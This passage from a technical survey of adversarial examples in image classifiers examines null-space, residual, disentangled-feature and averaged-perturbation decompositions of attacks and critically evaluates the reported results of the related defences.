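The formula uses the rank instead of the number of outputs because the two can differ. The matrix in the third row has as many outputs as inputs, but its rank is only 766. Apart from such cases, the size of the null space follows from design choices such as the patch size, so it is a poor measure of how well a network resists attacks.

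### What attacks leave in the null space

An attack that follows the gradient exactly has no harmless part. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is Aᵀu, where A is the layer's matrix and u is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. For any v in the null space of A, v·(Aᵀu) = (Av)·u = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to every harmless direction. The harmless parts that Chen and colleagues extracted from PGD perturbations must therefore come from other steps in the procedure, such as taking the sign of the gradient or keeping pixels within their range.

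In the example with three inputs, u = (1, 1) gives the gradient (1, 1, 2), whose sign vector is (1, 1, 1). The harmless part accounts for one ninth of the sign vector's squared length. The effective part is (2/3, 2/3, 4/3), and its largest entry, 4/3, exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 1. An attacker with that budget can use the whole sign vector but not its effective part alone, so here the harmless part helps keep the attack within the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget the harmless part is wasted, because dropping it always shortens the perturbation.

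The split cannot be used to restore the right answer. Anyone with the weights can remove the harmless part of an adversarial input x′ without knowing the benign original, but this leaves Ax′ unchanged, so the network gives the same wrong answer.

Detection is hardly more promising, because the null-space part of x′ contains the benign image's own content as well as whatever the attack added there. A white-box attacker can also change the harmless part of the perturbation without weakening the attack.

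### Harmless to the model but not to a person

Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, show how far a null space can lead a model's decision away from the correct one. The first layer of their MNIST digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to 32 numbers, leaving a 752-dimensional null space. They trained the network on the digits and on copies at 20% of the original strength, and it classified more than 99.7% of both training sets correctly.

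They then combined the part of a "cover" image that lies in the null space, which the network ignores, with the part of a "hidden" image that lies outside it, at 20% strength. A 7 combined with a hidden 2 still looks like a 7, with some noise, but the network labelled it 2 with 99.9% confidence. In a similar collection of clothing pictures, a pair of trousers combined with a hidden shirt was labelled "shirt" with 86.4% confidence. The faint shirt alone got exactly the same confidence, as the theory predicts.

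Each combined picture differs from the faint hidden image by a perturbation that has no effect on the model but changes what a person sees. This is an extreme form of the invariance-based error that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Li and Short selected the examples and judged the likeness by eye, without a panel of human labellers.

They also argue that adversarial training cannot solve the problem. This is true of the null space's size, because a layer with 784 inputs and 32 outputs has at least 752 harmless dimensions whatever its weights are, but training can still influence which directions those are. A convolutional first layer usually avoids the problem. A single 3 × 3 kernel without padding has a null space of 108 dimensions on a 28 × 28 image, but with six kernels a change goes unregistered only if it cancels out in all six, and normally no change does.

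### Hiding images and identifying models

Chen and colleagues propose using harmless perturbations to protect privacy. A user could add to a sensitive photograph the harmless perturbation that alters it most within the valid pixel range, then send only the altered photograph to a remote server for classification.

They compared this with adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to CIFAR-10 images. The harmless changes did not reduce accuracy, while the noise reduced it by 32.46 percentage points. The harmless changes hid more than the noise did as measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical (0.47 against 0.68), but less as measured by LPIPS, where higher means more different (0.20 against 0.30). Noise this mild often leaves a photograph recognisable, so hiding about as much as it does is weak evidence of privacy.

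Anyone who knows A can compute the effective part of the original from the altered image, because the two images share it. In Chen and colleagues' network, that part covers 2,560 of the 3,072 dimensions. Knowledge of what photographs usually look like might fill in much of the rest, although Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the original, because infinitely many images fit the altered one.

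They also propose using these perturbations to identify models. A perturbation that leaves one network's output unchanged usually changes another's, because their weights differ, so it could serve as a fingerprint that reveals when a provider has changed a model. However, a fingerprint from the first layer would miss the change if the provider retrained only the later layers, because the same perturbations would still leave the output unchanged.

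### Directions that are nearly harmless

Liu and colleagues looked for something like a null space in the later, non-linear layers of vision transformers by searching for a single vector v that they could add to the patch outputs of every image with little effect on the network's final scores. They minimised the average change in those scores minus λ log‖v‖, where the second term stops v from shrinking to zero. They found vectors of various lengths that changed few predictions. Shuffling a vector's entries keeps its length but made these vectors much more damaging, so their small effect depended on their direction and not just their length.

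They then trained the networks further with such vectors added, to enlarge the set of nearly harmless changes. For ViT-small on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 74.19% to 77.47% on benign images and from 13.79% to 25.95% against the fast gradient sign method. Training with random noise instead raised accuracy against the attack to 23.18%, so most of that gain did not depend on finding nearly harmless directions. Training on PGD examples raised it to 39.37% but lowered benign accuracy to 70.53%.

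### Projecting away the sensitive directions

Johnson and Rim take the opposite approach in their work of August 2026. Instead of finding directions that cannot matter, they compute a few that should matter a lot and delete the perturbation's movement along them. The method, called low-rank Householder expansion, starts by rewriting the ReLU. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, and |z| has the same length as z, a mirror reflection can turn z into |z|. If v is the unit vector along z − |z|, then

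|z| = z − 2v(v·z)  and therefore  ReLU(z) = z − v(v·z)

For z = (3, −4), the unit vector v along the negative part of z is (0, −1), and v·z = 4. The ReLU subtracts (v·z)v = (0, −4) from z, which leaves (3, 0). It removes only the component along the single direction v, however many negative entries z has.

Making this substitution in every layer and multiplying out splits the network into a part with no ReLUs and a correction that depends on the input. The linear part of the correction responds only to movement along the directions

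W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ v_ℓ

where W₁ to W_ℓ are the weight matrices up to layer ℓ and v_ℓ is the direction that layer's ReLU removes. There is one such direction for each ReLU layer. Johnson and Rim's network for MNIST has seven, four of which come from rewriting its two max-pooling layers as ReLUs. The calculation uses the benign image but not its label.

In the component test described earlier, deleting these directions corrected about two thirds of the successful attacks, while deleting seven random directions corrected about 9%. The attacks' success rate varied by 0.11 percentage points across five trials with different random directions, so the choice of random directions cannot explain the gap.

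Moving an image along one of the seven directions fooled the network much less often than the full attacks did. Steps within the attacks' own budget fooled it on at most about 1% of images. For steps up to three times the budget, Johnson and Rim report a total of 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random directions, but the 7.79% is the sum of the rates for six step sizes and may count some images more than once. Most attacks seem to need some movement along the seven directions, but one alone is rarely enough. An attack can combine all seven with other directions, which this test did not cover.

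All seven directions have the form W₁ᵀu, so they are perpendicular to the null space of the first layer. They therefore cover a small piece of the effective part in Chen and colleagues' split. That exact split would not help in this network, because the first layer turns 784 pixels into 50,176 numbers and normally has no null space. The Householder split isolates a smaller part of the perturbation but lacks the exact split's guarantee, since some attacks still work after the directions are deleted and the directions describe the network only near the benign image.

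The projection needs the benign original, so Johnson and Rim build their defence into training, where the original is available. They shift the network's output along the directions in which the correction can move it, and penalise the network if its label changes. Against white-box attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the image's length, this raised accuracy from 71.47% to 88.47%. Training with 40-step PGD reached 93.69% but took almost nine times as long per pass through the data. For budgets up to 2%, the two methods differed by at most 10 of the 10,000 test images, but neither had much room to improve on the undefended network, which kept at least 98.63% accuracy.

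## Learning to separate class information from the rest of the image

A network can learn to divide each image into a part that reveals its class and a part that holds everything else, whereas principal components and null spaces come from fixed formulas applied to data or weights. Yang and colleagues trained such a network, the class-disentangled variational autoencoder (CD-VAE), and checked which part an attack changes.

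### How CD-VAE divides an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that adds some randomness when it compresses an image. Its encoder turns the image x into a mean and a spread for each number in a list z. The network draws z at random from that distribution, and a decoder turns z into an image G(x). A penalty pulls the distribution towards the same standard bell curve for every image. This limits how much information z can hold about x, so G(x) is usually a blurred copy of x.

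CD-VAE subtracts this copy from the original and gives a classifier D only the residual, R(x) = x − G(x). It trains both networks together to minimise

reconstruction error of G(x) + β · penalty on z − γ · log D(R(x))[y]

where D(R(x))[y] is the probability that D gives to the true label y. The weight β was 0.2 in the main experiments, and γ sets how much classification counts against reconstruction.

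The two goals conflict. If G rebuilt the image perfectly, the residual would be blank and D could do no better than chance, whereas a blank output from G would leave the whole image in the residual but make the reconstruction error large. A good compromise is for G to rebuild the lighting, colours and background and leave out the small regions that D needs for classification. With a small γ, the residual of an ImageNet photograph shows mainly details such as a dog's nose and tongue. A larger γ adds more of the animal to the residual and makes G(x) blurrier, though G(x) keeps the colours and overall shapes.

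This objective allows both parts to hold the same class information. Suppose G could return the image at 90% strength. The reconstruction error would be small, and the residual would be the same image at 10% strength, which D could still learn to classify. The penalty on z discourages such a faithful copy, but no term penalises class information in G(x). A separate classifier trained only on G(x) labelled 75.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even with γ = 2, a setting that favours classification.

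### Where the perturbation lands

We can pass a benign image x and its attacked version x′ through the same trained CD-VAE. Since the two parts of any image add up to that image, the perturbation splits exactly:

δ = x′ − x = [G(x′) − G(x)] + [R(x′) − R(x)] = δ_G + δ_R

For instance, suppose an attack raises a pixel from 0.60 to 0.63, and G returns 0.55 before the attack and 0.56 after it. The residual goes from 0.05 to 0.07, so δ_G is 0.01 and δ_R is 0.02. These add up to exactly the pixel's total change of 0.03, and they would do so even if the network had learned to separate class information poorly. Computing δ_G and δ_R requires the benign original, but a deployed system can compute G(x′) and R(x′) without it.

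Yang and colleagues measured the parts for PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, a subset with 203 classes. The table gives mean ℓ2 lengths, in rescaled pixel units, and the shares of squared length calculated from them:

| Attacked network | δ | δ_G | δ_R | Share of δ_G | Share of δ_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.60 | 1.11 | 5.42 | 4% | 94% |
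| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 6.57 | 4.14 | 4.68 | 40% | 51% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 39.09 | 16.56 | 40.97 | 18% | 110% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because δ_G and δ_R need not be perpendicular. On restricted ImageNet, δ_R is longer than δ, so the two parts partly cancel each other.

Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks mostly target the regions a classifier attends to, which they identify with R(x). They explain the second row by saying that a robust network relies on both parts, so an attacker has to change both.

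A simpler explanation for most of the table is that a VAE can't reproduce fine detail. The residual of a benign CIFAR-10 image has a mean length of 12.72, more than twice that of the perturbation. A network that leaves out so much of the image will probably also leave out a faint pattern of pixel changes, whether or not the pattern is related to the class. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) relies on this effect in a different setting, where someone has added perturbations to training images to spoil what a network learns from them. When the limit on z is tight, the VAE's residual contains most of the added perturbation. The 4% share of δ_G on CIFAR-10 is also close to what Shamir and colleagues found with an ordinary autoencoder, whose estimated manifold contained 3.2% of a PGD perturbation and 4.2% of a random direction.

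The adversarially trained network shows that not every perturbation ends up in the residual. But this may only be because attacks on robust networks are smoother and easier to see, in which case any autoencoder would reproduce more of them. Controls using random noise of the same length and a VAE trained without the classifier would help to test this explanation.

Yang and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of 0.9997 between G(x) and G(x′), compared with 0.9460 between R(x) and R(x′). This comparison is less informative than it seems, because G(x) is about three times as long as R(x) on restricted ImageNet. Even if the whole perturbation went into G(x) at right angles to it, the similarity between G(x) and G(x′) would still be 0.995.

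With larger budgets, more of the perturbation appears in the reconstruction. On restricted ImageNet, the length of δ_G rises from 31% of the length of δ at a budget of 48/255 to 54% at 255/255. Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that attackers use up the class information in R(x) before they change G(x). It could also be that larger perturbations have coarser patterns, which a VAE can reproduce.

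### Which part does the classifier use?

If attacks land in R(x) because the classifier relies on it, an ordinary classifier should do well on R(x) and badly on G(x). Yang and colleagues trained separate classifiers on whole images, on residuals and on reconstructions, then tested each one on all three. These are the accuracies with γ = 2:

| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on x | Tested on R(x) | Tested on G(x) |
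|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | x | 96.01% | 92.68% | 18.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | R(x) | 95.81% | 96.20% | 18.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | G(x) | 51.84% | 25.67% | 75.25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | x | 82.53% | 11.17% | 65.26% |
| Restricted ImageNet | R(x) | 63.33% | 82.14% | 5.36% |
| Restricted ImageNet | G(x) | 44.46% | 1.71% | 74.08% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the prediction. The ordinary classifier, trained on x, loses little accuracy on the residual and nearly all of it on the reconstruction. On restricted ImageNet the pattern reverses, and the classifier scores 65.26% on G(x) but only 11.17% on R(x). Yang and colleagues mention the 11.17% as the one exception to the rule that classifiers trained on x and R(x) do well on each other's inputs. The exception is important because they attacked this kind of network. Most of the perturbation still landed in R(x), which the classifier could hardly use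 on its own.

The low score does not prove that the classifier makes no use of the details in R(x). The classifier was not trained on residuals, and it may misclassify an image without its usual colours and background even if the nose and ears are intact. The same problem affects the 18.86% on CIFAR-10. Adding δ_G alone and δ_R alone to the benign image would be a better test, because the classifier would then receive a complete image each time. Without that test, the lengths show where the perturbation is but not which part of it changes the prediction.

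### Detecting attacks in the residual

A detector can examine R(x′) instead of x′, since the attack may stand out more once the reconstruction is removed. Yang and colleagues tried this with three existing detectors that compare a network's activations for an input with those for benign training images. Kernel density measures how densely the training images cluster around the input. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from class averages in standard deviations, much as whitening does for pixels.

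The table gives true negative rates at a 95% true positive rate on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Fast gradient sign, on x | Fast gradient sign, on R(x) | ℓ∞ PGD, on x | ℓ∞ PGD, on R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 42.38% | 57.10% | 73.12% | 96.56% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 69.05% | 92.60% | 71.52% | 87.54% |
| Mahalanobis | 94.91% | 99.68% | 77.23% | 99.13% |

The residual helped in every case, and also on restricted ImageNet. The improvement carried over to other attacks. A Mahalanobis detector trained only on fast-gradient-sign examples had an AUC against ℓ∞ PGD of 99.26% on R(x) and 96.34% on x.

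It is hard to say how much of this comes from the split, because the classifier, the attacked images and the detector's input all changed together. The detectors on x used the activations of an ordinary classifier and were tested on attacks against that classifier, while the detectors on R(x) used the activations of D and were tested on attacks against D. Running both versions on the same attacked images would isolate the effect of the residual. The iterative attacks also took only five steps, compared with 100 in the defence experiments.

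In a white-box test, PGD raised the classification loss while lowering the Mahalanobis distance. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the true negative rate fell to 27.64% on x and 59.25% on R(x). Under an ℓ2 budget, it was 27.16% on x and 87.97% on R(x). The residual still helps, but 59.25% is far below 99.13%. At 59.25%, the detector either misses about 41% of attacks or wrongly flags about 41% of benign images, depending on which inputs count as positives.

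### Classifying the reconstruction

If most of the perturbation goes into R(x′), G(x′) should be nearly clean, and a classifier given only G(x′) might label the image correctly. With this form of purification, CD-VAE kept 77.05% accuracy under grey-box ℓ∞ PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 78.02% under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 86.81% on benign images. The learned filter HGD did nearly as well under ℓ∞ PGD, but it has to be trained on adversarial examples, while CD-VAE was trained only on benign images.

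The defence depends less on separating class information than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues chose γ = 0.002 for the defence on CIFAR-10, a thousandth of the value in the cross-training test. A small γ lets G rebuild more of the image, including the parts that reveal the class. The defence therefore needs a reconstruction that keeps as much class information as possible while removing the perturbation, which is also the goal of an ordinary denoiser.

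Yang and colleagues also compare these figures with those of adversarially trained networks, which reached only 51.7% to 55.1% under ℓ∞ PGD when trained for that kind of attack. The comparison appears uneven because CD-VAE faced attacks made for another classifier, while the network that scored 51.7% was probably attacked directly, since it scored a similar 49.0% in their white-box tests. *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), from a different group, tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on PGD images made against an ordinary network, with almost the same budget. The adversarially trained network classified 79.55% of them correctly, slightly more than CD-VAE.

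The defence did poorly against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Accuracy was 19.41% on CIFAR-10 and 4.75% on restricted ImageNet. A VAE has to reproduce shapes to rebuild an image, so it probably reproduces small distortions of those shapes too.

A white-box attacker can target the reconstruction itself by searching for the δ that makes the classifier most wrong about G(x + δ). Attackers can fool a VAE into reconstructing an image of their choice, as Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. They found that methods designed to make the entries of z represent separate properties also make a VAE harder to fool, but worsen the reconstructions.

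Against such attackers, Yang and colleagues had to retrain the whole system, using attacked images that the classifier of G(x′) gets wrong or nearly gets wrong. For each image, this classifier learns to give the true label, while D learns to predict the most likely wrong label from R(x′). The aim is to move the misleading evidence from the reconstruction into the residual.

They compared the result with other trained defences on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for benign and attacked images, and PAT trains on attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. AutoAttack combines four strong attacks, the JPEG attack alters an image's frequencies, and ReColor changes its colours.

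| Defence | Benign | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 | JPEG | ReColor | StAdv | Mean, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-VAE, retrained | 81.2% | 40.5% | 43.1% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 27.4% | 51.4% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 48.7% | 71.0% | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | – | 60.6% | 9.2% | 31.0% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 60.3% | 53.5% | 7.8% | 40.3% |

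CD-VAE trained on ℓ∞ attacks, but its accuracy against them was 12 points lower than that of TRADES. It had the highest average accuracy against the kinds of attack it did not train on, though its lead over PAT was small and depends on averaging. An attacker who could choose the most damaging of the five attacks would reduce CD-VAE's accuracy to at most 27.4% and PAT's to at most 30.2%.

All these figures come from Yang and colleagues' own tests. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses the split, without retesting the defence, to explain a difficulty in reconstructing private images from a classifier's outputs. G(x) contains most of the variation between pixels, so a network trained to reduce reconstruction error learns mainly to reproduce G(x) rather than the class-related details in R(x).

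### Separate branches for the class and the attack

Yang, Guo and colleagues split a network's internal features instead of its input, and they place the attack in the opposite part, the features unrelated to the class. They assume that a perturbation mainly changes these features, and that the network misclassifies the image because it uses them along with the class-related ones.

An encoder turns the image into features z, and two further networks extract a class-specific part z_s and a class-irrelevant part z_i. Training uses benign and attacked images and has several goals:

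- A classifier must recover the correct label from z_s, whether or not the image was attacked.
- Another classifier must be able to tell benign from attacked images using z_i, but z_s should give it no clue.
- The class classifier should be unable to recover the label from z_i.
- The two parts should share as little information as possible, and together they must suffice to rebuild z.

After training, the system uses only z_s to classify.

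So training is part of the reason the attack ends up in z_i. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also suggests that the starting assumption is too strong for ordinary networks. Their network learned to classify benign images from perturbations, which would have been impossible if the perturbations contained nothing about the class.

Yang, Guo and colleagues did run something close to a component test. On MNIST, they combined the parts of benign and attacked images, rebuilt the features, and gave them to an ordinary classifier that they had fine-tuned on such combinations:

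| Class-specific part from | Class-irrelevant part from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Benign image | Benign image | 99.31% |
| Attacked image | Benign image | 99.02% |
| Benign image | Attacked image | 95.82% |
| Attacked image | Attacked image | 95.01% |

Replacing the class-irrelevant part, z_i, with its attacked version lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, while replacing the class-specific part lowers it by only 0.3. Most of the remaining damage is therefore in z_i. So z_i affects the model's decision when the classifier has access to it, even though it is supposed to be irrelevant to the correct decision. The effect is small because the network resists most of these attacks, so the test provides little evidence about how a successful attack on an undefended network divides between the two parts.

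In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy was 52.21% under 100-step PGD and 85.76% on benign images, compared with 50.32% and 84.66% for TRADES. Yang, Guo and colleagues prove that at the training objective's ideal optimum, z_s has the same distribution over attacked images as over benign ones. They expect this to close the gap between benign accuracy and accuracy under attack, but in these tests the gap was still over 33 points. Equal distributions also do not guarantee equal accuracy. If an attack swapped the features of cats and dogs, the overall distribution could stay the same while every cat and dog was misclassified.

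### Salient and trivial features

*Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines salient and trivial features using pairs of images, each made up of a benign image x and its attacked version x′. Let h be the output of a network's last fully connected layer. The salient features of x′ are h(x), and its trivial features are h(x′). For the benign image x, both are h(x).

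The trivial features are everything the network computes from the attacked image, and the salient features are what it would have computed without the attack. The two are not components of a sum, and the difference between them is the whole effect of δ on that layer. The trivial features lead the network to the wrong class, so they matter a great deal to its decision, although Chen, Chen and colleagues describe them as unrelated to the class.

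A deployed system doesn't have h(x), so it has to estimate it. Two generators are trained on pairs of benign and attacked images. One turns h(x′) into an estimate of h(x), and the other reproduces h(x′). During training, a discriminator learns to distinguish generated features from real ones, which pushes both generators to produce realistic features. Once deployed, the system gives the estimated salient features to the classifier to restore the label. It also gives both generators' outputs to a detector, which checks for the difference between them that an attack should cause.

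The detection rate was nearly 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the classifier recovered the right label in about 90% of cases on average. Detectors trained on one type of attack recognised others more than 98% of the time. The repair lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy on benign images from 99.50% to 91.71%, although the other five networks lost less than 1.5 points.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also report a test against an attacker who knows the defence, but this attacker only made the perturbation almost 100 times larger. It did not optimise against the generators or the detector, so this was not a white-box attack. The system detected around 70% of the altered images and restored the original label 52% to 59% of the time. The researchers note that people can hardly tell what the altered images show, so the original label may no longer have been correct.

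### A mask that ignores the background

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) learns which of a network's final features to use. It trains on labelled benign images and needs neither attacked images nor pairs. A mask divides the features into salient ones, z_s, and non-salient ones, z_n, and the classifier receives only z_s.

For each feature i, let T_i be the sum of its squared deviations from its overall average, and W_i the sum of its squared deviations from the average of each image's own class. The mask value is

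m_i = λ_n T_i / (λ_s W_i + λ_n T_i)

where λ_s and λ_n are weights in the training objective. A feature counts as salient if m_i is above 0.5, which happens when W_i/T_i is below λ_n/λ_s. With λ_s twice as large as λ_n, a feature with T = 100 and W = 10 gets a value of 0.83 because it differs mostly between classes. One with T = 100 and W = 90 gets 0.36 because it varies almost as much within each class. Unlike PCA, this rule uses labels, so it can keep a feature that varies little overall as long as it tracks the class.

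Training alternates between the network and the mask. The network pulls salient features towards their class averages and non-salient features towards the overall average. Two further penalties use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, to reduce how much z_s depends on the input and how much z_n depends on the label. The classification loss ensures that z_s retains enough information about the input to identify its class.

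Miklautz and colleagues prove a bound on how much perturbations of ℓ2 length up to r can change the network's outputs, averaged over inputs:

average change ≤ C · r · √(k·s) · HSIC(x, z_s) + terms that shrink faster than r

Here k is the number of classes, s is the number of salient features, and C contains the remaining constants, including how steeply the encoder can respond to its input. The bound explains why the method tries to keep both s and the dependence small. The bound assumes that inputs follow a bell curve with a cut-off, which photographs do not. It also limits only the average, so some images may be much more vulnerable.

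In one experiment, the irrelevant part of each image is known in advance. Each image shows two digits side by side, and the label is the left digit. PGD could change the right digit by any amount within the pixel range. Under this attack, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96.86% to 31.76%, while H-SPLID's fell from 97.14% to 87.46%, even though H-SPLID was given no information that the right half was irrelevant.

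With photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, Miklautz and colleagues attacked either the background alone or the whole image. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

| Network | No attack | Background only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 41.6% | 20.9% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 59.6% | 48.8% |

H-SPLID depends less on the background, but attacking the background still causes errors on more than a third of the images. H-SPLID also improves accuracy under attacks on the whole image, so its benefit isn't limited to the background. All the networks trained only on benign images, and the attack budget is a quarter of the 8/255 used in most CIFAR-10 tests, so these accuracies do not show how H-SPLID compares with adversarial training.

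The PGD results are less reliable than the AutoAttack results. When PGD could change only one block of the background, the accuracy of a network trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small, rose from 43.9% at a budget of 25/255 to 76.9% at 255/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise with the budget under a good attack.

H-SPLID cannot separate features that always occur together. If every bear in the training set stood in a forest, the trees would predict the label as well as the bear does, and H-SPLID could not learn from the data alone that the trees are irrelevant. Miklautz and colleagues point out that separating the two would require outside knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues found the same difficulty with features that happen to match the label in a tidy dataset.

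### Why the methods disagree about where the attack is

Yang and colleagues locate the attack mainly in the class-related part of an image, while Yang, Guo and colleagues locate it in the class-irrelevant part. The CD-VAE group noticed the contradiction and suggested that splitting pixels and splitting internal features can have very different properties. H-SPLID shows that this can't be the whole explanation. It splits internal features, but its classifier uses only the class-related part, z_s, so every successful attack has to change that part. Changes to z_n, like changes in a layer's null space, can't affect the classifier's output.

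Part of the disagreement is about what "class-related" means. In the earlier two-number example, the attacker flipped the model's answer by lowering the second number, which the oracle does not use. That number is class-related if the term means affecting the class the model predicts, but not if it means affecting the correct class.

CD-VAE uses each meaning at a different stage. After training on benign images, R(x) contains evidence for the correct class. During retraining against white-box attacks, D learns to find the wrong class in R(x′), and the evidence for the correct class is supposed to stay in G(x′). The residual of an attacked image then has nearly the same role as the branch that Yang, Guo and colleagues call class-irrelevant.

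## Features that people can recognise

A perturbation made for an ordinary network usually looks like noise when magnified. It could still contain something a person would recognise, such as the outline of the object, hidden by changes specific to the network under attack. One way to look for such a pattern is to separate the parts a perturbation shares with attacks on other networks from the parts specific to one network.

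### Architecture, data and chance

He and colleagues suppose that a perturbation reflects three properties of the attacked network, namely its architecture, its training data and the random weights it started from. They write

δ = δ_arch + δ_data + δ_noise

where δ_noise is the part that depends on the random start.

Averaging perturbations over networks should remove the part that differs from one network to the next. Suppose that attacks on retrained copies of a network give perturbations s + n₁, s + n₂ and so on, where s is the same for every copy and the n terms are unrelated and average to zero. Averaging over m copies keeps s and reduces the squared length of the noise to about 1/m of its original value. In the experiment described earlier, the shared direction accounted for about 8% of a perturbation's squared length. Starting from 8%, averaging ten perturbations would raise the shared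 part to 47%, and averaging 270 would raise it to 96%.

He et al. do the averaging inside the attack by targeting the average output of nine retrained copies. This gives the shared part from the earlier component test, here δ_arch + δ_data, and the peculiar part is δ_noise. To split the shared part, they attack copies of three other architectures, which gives δ_data. They then remove the shared part's component along δ_data, and the remainder is δ_arch.

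The noise part fooled the original network nearly as often as the whole perturbation did, but it fooled fresh copies of that network on only 20.3% of images. The whole perturbation fooled the fresh copies on 46.7%, and the shared part on 59.5%. The second split gave these fooling rates on fresh copies:

| Source architecture | δ_arch, same architecture | δ_arch, other architectures | δ_data, same architecture | δ_data, other architectures |
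|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.9% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.1% | 26.0% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 44.8% | 26.2% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| SENet-18 | 38.6% | 29.8% | 54.8% | 63.8% |

As expected, δ_data works about equally well across architectures, while δ_arch works better on its own. But δ_arch still contains a lot of noise, evidently because it was made using only four copies of the architecture, too few to average the noise away. It fooled those four copies on 47% to 58% of images, well above its rate on fresh copies of the same architecture.

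### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, average on a much larger scale and look at the result. They give two reasons why a recognisable pattern might stay hidden in a single perturbation. Gradients are noisy, and each network has learned only some of the useful features, so an attack on it changes only those. Averaging should reduce the noise and also assemble the missing pieces. Their averaged perturbation for an image x is

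V(x) = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j V_i(x + N_ij)

where V_i is the perturbation that an attack makes for network i, and N_ij is slight random noise added to the image. They used 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, with m = 270 networks and n = 10 noisy copies per network. The noisy copies provide more perturbations to average, but all ten from one network share its peculiarities, so only the number of networks reduces those.

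The results depend on the attacker's aim. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as success, and the averaged perturbations look like a negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark with light and dark reversed. Menn and colleagues call this masking. Adding the negative to the photograph slightly lowers the contrast of the features the network uses to identify the shark, which lowers the score for "shark".

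A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class. Its averaged perturbations tend to add features of that class, an effect Menn and colleagues call generation. When a hen was given the target "cock", its crest became larger and redder. A Siamese cat with the target "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes.

Generation is harder to see than masking. An earlier paper, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), explains that attacks on different networks must all weaken the features of the same car, but can add the features of a plane in many different ways. These added features tend to cancel when the perturbations are averaged. Menn and colleagues therefore chose target classes close to the original, so their examples show generation under favourable conditions.

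To test whether people can recognise the masking, Menn and colleagues inverted the averaged perturbations, adjusted their brightness and contrast, and asked people to choose the class from a list of 20. Twelve people judged each quarter of the images. Without the best and worst score in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

They also did not restrict pixel values to the valid range, as attacks normally do. Under that restriction, a fully white pixel can only get darker, which alone would print a faint negative of the photograph onto the perturbation and could have produced the same result.

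People saw only averaged perturbations, so a network that had not been used to make the perturbations was tested on both single-network and averaged ones. It classified 4.5% to 5.5% of the single-network perturbations correctly, which is about chance, and 38% to 56% of the averaged ones. On MNIST, single-network perturbations were partly recognisable, with 17% to 46% classified correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

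The outlines also appeared with two attacks that don't use gradients, so they are not just a by-product of gradients. This evidence is thinner because the averages took hours or days to compute, and Menn and colleagues made them for only 40 images with one attack and 10 with the other. They judged the averages by eye.

### Does the recognisable part do the damage?

Menn and colleagues then compared how well single and averaged perturbations work as attacks. They moved every pixel up or down by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the perturbation's sign at that pixel. The single perturbation came from an attack on ResNet-50, while the averaged one was made without any of the four networks in the test.

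| Change to the image | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Mean accuracy of the other three networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Random signs | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Perturbation made for ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Perturbation averaged over 270 networks | 13.0% | 13.2% |

Averaging produces a perturbation that works on almost any network. But the single perturbation fooled ResNet-50 every time, even though another network could not recognise anything in such perturbations. A successful attack on one known network therefore does not need a visible outline, which agrees with the strong effect of δ_noise on the network it was made for.

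Menn and colleagues nevertheless argue that recognisable features are critical. To support this, they used hand-drawn outlines of the objects to split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. They then changed each pixel in the chosen part by 0.02. The object part alone lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the background part lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. The object part had this larger effect even though the objects covered only 0.83 times the area of the backgrounds, so it made up about 45% of the two parts' combined squared length.

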